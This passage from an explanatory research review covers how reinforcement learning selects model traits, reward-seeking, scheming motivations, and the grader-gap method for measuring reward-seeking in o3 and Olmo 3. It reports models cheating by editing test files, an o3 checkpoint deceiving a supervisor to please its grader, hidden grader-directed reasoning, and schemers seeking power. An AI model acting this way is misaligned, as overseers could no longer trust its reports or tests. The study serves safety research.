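A second experiment came closer to a prediction. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Qwen3.5-2B-Base into components, and tracked 15 of them while training the model on arithmetic word problems. Before training, five of these had the strongest association with correct answers, five had the strongest association with wrong answers, and five had almost no association with either. Training changed only the layers above the one they measured, so the transmission term was zero.

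The first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed close to its starting level overall. The changes levelled off after three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation with reward therefore indicated whether a component would become more or less active, but not by how much.

### When the grader has traits of its own

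In the arithmetic experiment, a fixed rule assigned the reward. When another model judges the outputs, its scores may favour some of them for reasons unrelated to the task. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait of the judge can pass into the trained model through these scores. In one of its tasks with a Llama model, the trained model moved in the judge's direction in 40 of 42 combinations of judge and traits. The effect can be fragile. For one pair of animals, elephant and tiger, the model moved the opposite way, but only when the test question was worded as in training.

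The Price equation suggests how such a transfer could work. A judge's scores need only correlate slightly with some feature of the outputs, and that feature could be as hard to notice as the patterns in lists of numbers that made a student model prefer cats.

If developers know which trait they don't want, they can penalise it. Soubki and colleagues suggest the reward

task reward − λ × trait score,

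where λ sets the size of the penalty. However, this selects against whatever the score measures, which may not be the trait itself. Suppose the score counts the shortcuts that a model mentions in its written reasoning. The penalty could then teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while it goes on taking them.

### Traits that earn the same reward

In the table of four answers, both right answers became 20 per cent more likely. Real training can favour the more common one. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, analysed a policy that chooses among a few actions. Each action has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability. On average, a policy-gradient step changes the logit of action i in proportion to

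pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where pᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. If two actions both earn r, the logarithm of the ratio p₁/p₂ changes at a rate proportional to

(p₁ − p₂)(r − r̄).

This is positive if action 1 is more common and some other action earns less than r. The more common action therefore keeps increasing relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. In the table, the push is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the right answer with a compliment and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the one without. Under this rule, the share of compliments would slowly approach 100 per cent instead of levelling off at 60.

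If the two actions start out equally common, chance can determine which one training favours. Training estimates each step from a limited number of samples, so whichever action comes up more often at first gains an early advantage. In simulations from the same starting point, Geodesic found that different runs ended with different actions, and that larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

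Reward can also strengthen a common action faster than a rare one that earns more, at least for a while. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 80 per cent of the time and earn 0.8 on average, cheating always earns 1, and giving up earns 0. If the model makes honest attempts 20 per cent of the time and cheats 2 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.18. The push towards an action is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which gives 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.124 for honest attempts and 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016 for cheating, so the model first learns to try honestly. But if it reaches 98 per cent honest attempts and 2 per cent cheating, the average reward is 0.804. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, and every further step favours cheating. In this example, starting with far more honest attempts than cheating delays the cheating, but enough training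 eventually produces it.

The same mathematics applies to the reasons behind an action. Geodesic simulated a model with two ways of thinking, one aligned and one misaligned, that succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Runs that started with different proportions of the two had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned kind behaved well in the new setting.

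These are toy models, and Geodesic does not treat them as proof that language models behave the same way. But it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models to mix several ways of behaving and then saw similar dynamics under reinforcement learning. The mixtures were artificial, so we don't yet know how much this effect matters in ordinary training.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

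Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general account of why traits spread. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions according to what the model believes its grader rewards.

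This is probably because training can improve a general strategy on more responses. Suppose training consists of 10,000 responses, spread evenly over the environments. With 10 environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them can improve on 1,000 responses. With 1,000 environments, it can improve on only 10. A strategy that carries over fully from one environment to another can improve on all 10,000 in both cases.

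An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works this out in a toy model. It divides responses into those that reason about the grader and those that use a *local skill*, meaning whatever works in that environment without any thought of reward. Three quantities then determine which kind wins:

- the skill gap, or how much more often one kind of response succeeds than the other;
- the learnability of each skill, or how fast it improves with use;
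- transfer, or how much practice in one environment helps in another.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate the local skill if it starts out more successful and the local skill doesn't improve too fast. It can also do so without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. With many environments, transfer speeds up the effective learning of both, and if reward-seeking transfers better, adding environments eventually makes it dominant. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes. On a log-log plot of its initial frequency against the number of environments, the boundary where it becomes dominant is close to a straight line.

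The result depends on assumptions that are hard to check. In its simulations of varied environments, *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking is more successful on average than local skills and transfers at least as well. It also assumes that improving at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. A commenter on the post raises the more basic objection that other skills transfer too, such as arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. More varied training could therefore strengthen the general skills that designers want, and the argument favours reward-seeking only where thinking about the grader earns reward that those skills do not.

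The post proposes testing the model on language models deliberately given different skill gaps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) began a separate line of work that tries to measure reward-seeking in real models.

### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask more broadly which motivations a highly capable model could have after training. They define a *motivation* for X as a pattern in the model's computation that favours actions predicted to lead to X. Like "goal" in the coin experiments, the term only describes behaviour. Their principle is that training strengthens a pattern when the actions it favours cause that strengthening.

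They apply it to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate responses. A simplified version of their causal graph is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

*Influence in deployment* is how much a pattern determines what the model does once people are using it. We assess a motivation by finding its goal on the graph and asking whether pursuing that goal competently would increase the pattern's influence.

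Which traits reward strengthens can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants to raise the reward figure recorded in a log file. If it can only do so by passing more tests, it also earns more actual reward, and training strengthens that motivation. If it can edit the log file without changing the reward used in training, it can achieve its goal without earning more reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation.

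Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that can earn the maximum reward on this graph. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. *Schemers* pursue a result further along the graph, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and seek reward because it leads to the influence they need. *Kludges* are combinations of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, weighted so that together they produce the most rewarded behaviour. Some of these motivations may be active only in certain situations, so a model might, for example, cheat on coding tasks but behave well in conversation.

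Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all behave alike in training, but might not afterwards. Fitness-seekers would probably keep doing whatever is rewarded, which makes them easier to control in one sense. Schemers would try to gain long-term power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behaviour would depend on its parts.

Developers can distinguish some of these motivations with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that seeks influence refuses, because accepting would reduce its influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accordingly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of similar motivations and doesn't single it out as the one that training produces.

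The motivation that designers intend usually doesn't earn the most reward. For example, if one of ten tests is wrong, a model that writes the program its user wants passes nine, while a model that will do anything to pass tests passes all ten. Designers can reduce this disadvantage by correcting the tests, or by changing the training instructions to match what is rewarded, as inoculation prompting does. The disadvantage may also not determine the outcome, because training rarely produces the behaviour that would earn the most reward. A model that never tries to cheat during training cannot be rewarded for cheating, which is also part of Turner's argument against expecting reward-seekers.

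### What the reward leaves open

The behavioural selection model excludes many motivations, since an agent that didn't care about passing tests or anything connected with it would earn little. But reward cannot choose among motivations that all earn the maximum. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian inference, in which the conclusion depends both on the evidence and on a prior, meaning how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. Here, selection by reward plays the part of the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. They list several such considerations:

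| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| One general goal may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges |
| There are very many possible long-term goals | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Reasoning from a distant goal to the next action takes time | Fitness-seekers over schemers, and kludges over both |
| A schemer that only ever seeks reward in training may lose its other tendencies | Reward-seekers over schemers |
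| Pretraining and developers' written specifications may make the intended motivation prominent | The intended motivation |

Several of these factors work against each other, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't say how much weight each should get. The prior also matters. In Geodesic's simulations, training amplified any initial difference between two equally rewarded ways of thinking.

In the simple graph, reward is also the only route to deployment. In practice, companies test a model before they release it, and change the training if they dislike what they find. A pure reward-seeker may no longer be among the fittest, because a test outside training might expose it. This pressure works against misaligned motivations only if the tests can detect them, and it also favours motivations that lead to good test results for the wrong reasons.

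Mallen has since said that he should have stressed another omission, the effect of a model's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations. He thinks this might be the main influence. He also expects motivations to change during deployment once models have better memory, keep learning and communicate more with one another. He compares this to human culture, which explains much of what people want today that natural selection among their ancestors does not.

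## Has any model been shown to pursue its grader's approval?

Some models have, in a limited sense. Their behaviour follows what they believe their grader rewards, even when they also believe that users or developers want the opposite. The main evidence comes from checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a run that included no safety training. Nobody has shown that these models seek approval for its own sake, and an attempt to find the same effect in another model failed.

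### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other, as Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, shows with an example of each combination:

| Example | Reward hacking? | Reward-seeking? |
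|---|---|---|
| In a racing game, an agent steers its boat in circles to hit targets for points and never finishes the race | yes | no |
| A model could hard-code the answers to some tests, but expects a grader to notice and writes a correct program | no | yes |
| A model hard-codes the answers because it expects this to earn more reward | yes | yes |
| A model writes a correct program without considering reward | no | no |

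The agent in the boat game has no concept of a grader, so it can't be seeking a grader's approval. The model that predicts that a grader will notice cheating and the model whose reasoning never involves reward both write correct programs, so we can't tell them apart from those programs.

### Why more training cases may not help

In CoinRun, the agent learned to go for the coin after researchers added levels where going right did not earn the reward. Adding cases may not work against reward-seeking, because a grader assigns the reward in those cases too, and a model that understands its grader earns at least as much by doing what it rewards as by doing what the developers intend. An added case can penalize a reward-seeker only if the model misjudges the grader, and training may then correct only the misjudgement.

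In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues expect the same problem when developers train a model to stop misbehaving. The model may learn only that graders penalise a particular behaviour in a particular setting. The paper cites earlier work in which such training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

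### What models write about their graders

Some models reason openly about grading. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some transcripts they must have aimed at the grader without mentioning it.

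Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete guide. Another difficulty is that a capable model may recognise a test when the prompt states a grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. Its answer alone would have suggested that it put users first.

Activations can reveal a model's awareness of its grader when its reasoning doesn't. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. But a model can notice a grader without trying to please it. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness directly, a model earned less reward in training environments. The suppression mainly reduced superficial habits of style and presentation, according to passages quoted by a commenter on *Measuring reward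 seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a LessWrong post about the o3 study.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues extend the idea of reliance from features to beliefs: a model seeks reward to the extent that changing what it believes its grader rewards changes what it does. They change the belief by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on documents written as if a false claim were true. Their method has four steps:

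1. Choose two ways of writing the same code. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop.
2. Invent a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions but another authority, such as users, prefers loops. A language model then writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, in the form of news articles, internal memos, academic papers and so on.
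3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents. Fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the authorities prefer, but never a model that acts on it, because the fine-tuned copy might simply imitate that model. If f is one way of writing the code and R is the share of programs that use it, then

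grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other authority opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, other authority prefers it).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the other authority.

A simple model shows what this comparison removes. Suppose the log-odds of using f, which is the logarithm of R ÷ (1 − R), start at some habitual level b. A belief that the grader prefers f adds g, and a belief that the grader opposes it subtracts g. The other authority has a similar influence of size d. The log-odds are then b + g − d for the first copy and b − g + d for the second, so the gap in log-odds is

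(b + g − d) − (b − g + d) = 2(g − d).

The habit b cancels out, as does any effect that the two copies share, such as a greater tendency to use comprehensions after so many documents about them. The gap therefore measures only the difference between the two authorities' influence, and a gap of zero could mean that the model follows both equally or neither.

The researchers also use log-odds to average over tasks, because a gap in percentage points has little room to grow when R is near 0 or 100 per cent. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent and a rise from 1 to 2.7 per cent are both about one unit in log-odds.

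The second authority is needed because of what the researchers call *belief transfer*. If a model learns only that its grader rewards comprehensions, it may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early experiments with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law and started using comprehensions. When the documents state that the other authority wants the opposite, the model has no reason to infer this.

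### Does the gap point to the right authority?

To check the method, the researchers built three models with known dispositions from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They instructed the model to act for the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the responses in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to leave out the instruction, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each set of responses.

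On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority the model had learned to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points for comprehensions. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method was right about the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users.

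Højmark and colleagues blame this model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate tests showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its disposition least well. Its gaps had also moved towards users compared with the original's. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that the sign of a single gap is weak evidence of what a model is trying to please. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because if the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users, they will inflate the gap for both versions.

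The method also worked on two models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for writing programs that passed their tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table gives the grader gap, in percentage points, for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Grader against | Before learning to cheat | After |
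|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | average of users, leadership and EU law | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | average of users, leadership and EU law | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that trick. Kimi K2.5 changed less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The documents may also have affected it less because they were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which had less to do with Kimi's own situation. On one of the other sets of tasks, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error.

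### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from one o3 training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. They then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten involved temptations such as falsifying a compliance report, but here they scored only the style of the code.

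Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other authority was users, leadership or EU law. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task that required breaking a promise. On two other evaluations it was smaller, and for some pairs uncertain or slightly negative.

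For each pair that included the grader, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had grown. This estimate accounts for random variation in the programs they sampled, about 300 from each fine-tuned copy on each evaluation. It doesn't account for the possibility that a second o3 run, or a second round of fine-tuning, would have turned out differently.

The later checkpoints may also have been better at absorbing the documents, or their longer reasoning may have given them more chances to recall the documents. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* argues that if fine-tuning made the model follow whichever authority the documents described, the gap would have grown for every pair. But in the simple model above, absorbing the documents twice as well changes the gap from 2(g − d) to 4(g − d). This doubles a large gap but barely changes one near zero,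 so the flat results for the other pairs can't rule out better absorption by themselves. Højmark and colleagues examined absorption, longer reasoning and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the growth.

Their most striking result concerns honesty. They wrote new documents in which the grader rewards completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another set with these preferences swapped. They then gave the model a coding task in which it first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

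| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often after reading that the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any documents. After reading that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost never broke it. A model like this might pass an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty. In one transcript, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and decided to deceive the supervisor.

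The documents described situations much like this task, so their contents may have been easy to recall. In a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### The attempt with Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from the AI safety research training course ARENA 9.0, tried to reproduce the effect in an open model, Ai2's *Olmo 3*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Olmo 3 suits this test because Ai2 published its training data and checkpoints from before and after RLVR, whereas the o3 study depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The test again used synthetic documents that set the grader against another authority. Reinforcement learning did not produce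 the increase in reward-seeking reported for o3.

vigji compared a model before and after a whole stage of training, while the o3 study by Højmark and colleagues followed four points within one stage. vigji also trained adapters, small additions to the model like those in LoRA, while the o3 study changed all the weights. The use of adapters alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the original method had worked with LoRA on gpt-oss-120b.

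One explanation is that Olmo's training didn't make it seek reward. It may have had less reinforcement learning than o3, or fewer tasks on which thinking about the grader helped. But the method may also have missed an existing tendency. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the set-up was poor. Their fine-tuned models could often recall a false belief when asked directly, yet failed to use it in a task. Olmo 3 is also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, with at most 32 billion parameters, and may have a less definite concept of a grader for the documents to affect.

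One way to decide between these explanations is to train an Olmo model to please its grader and apply the same documents to it. If the documents produced a large gap in that model, the null result would be evidence about Olmo's training. vigji has published the code, the documents and every test output, which makes this check easier.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning increased how often Olmo wrote that someone might be evaluating it. The rate roughly doubled between two versions whose only difference was about three extra weeks of this training. If both findings hold, Olmo became more aware of evaluation without becoming more inclined to follow its grader.

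Two days after the Olmo result appeared, Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That claim is broader than these measurements support, because the growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, and the only reported attempt to find it in an open model failed. Meinke also points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. He argues that training had surely never rewarded this, so the models must have been pursuing reward in general. The incident is hard to explain as a directly rewarded habit, but a drive to finish the task might also explain it.

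### What the grader gap leaves open

The gap was measured in fine-tuned copies, so we have to assume that the documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. The researchers did not compare the copies with the original models on a broad range of other prompts. They also tested mostly short programming tasks and only a few authorities, so something else, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models, could influence the models more than the grader does.

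A model might also follow the grader out of loyalty to OpenAI, if it treats a grader that OpenAI built as better evidence of what the company wants than a statement from its leadership. This could explain some of the results on coding style, but it is less plausible when the model deceives its supervisor even though the documents stress that the leadership regards any deception as a serious failure.

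The method may stop working as models improve. In a reply under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that more capable models may recognise that the documents are false, and thinks developers could probably train even current models to do so. A model that recognised this could hide the tendency the documents are supposed to reveal.

The gap can't show why a model seeks approval. A model might seek it as an end in itself, or because approval protects its other goals, for example by making developers less likely to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking because both do what they believe the grader rewards while it is watching. But they could behave very differently once the grader has no power over them, because a model that sought approval only for protection would no longer have a reason to. Mallen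 and Shlegeris propose an honest test that might distinguish them, in which the model gets a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful.
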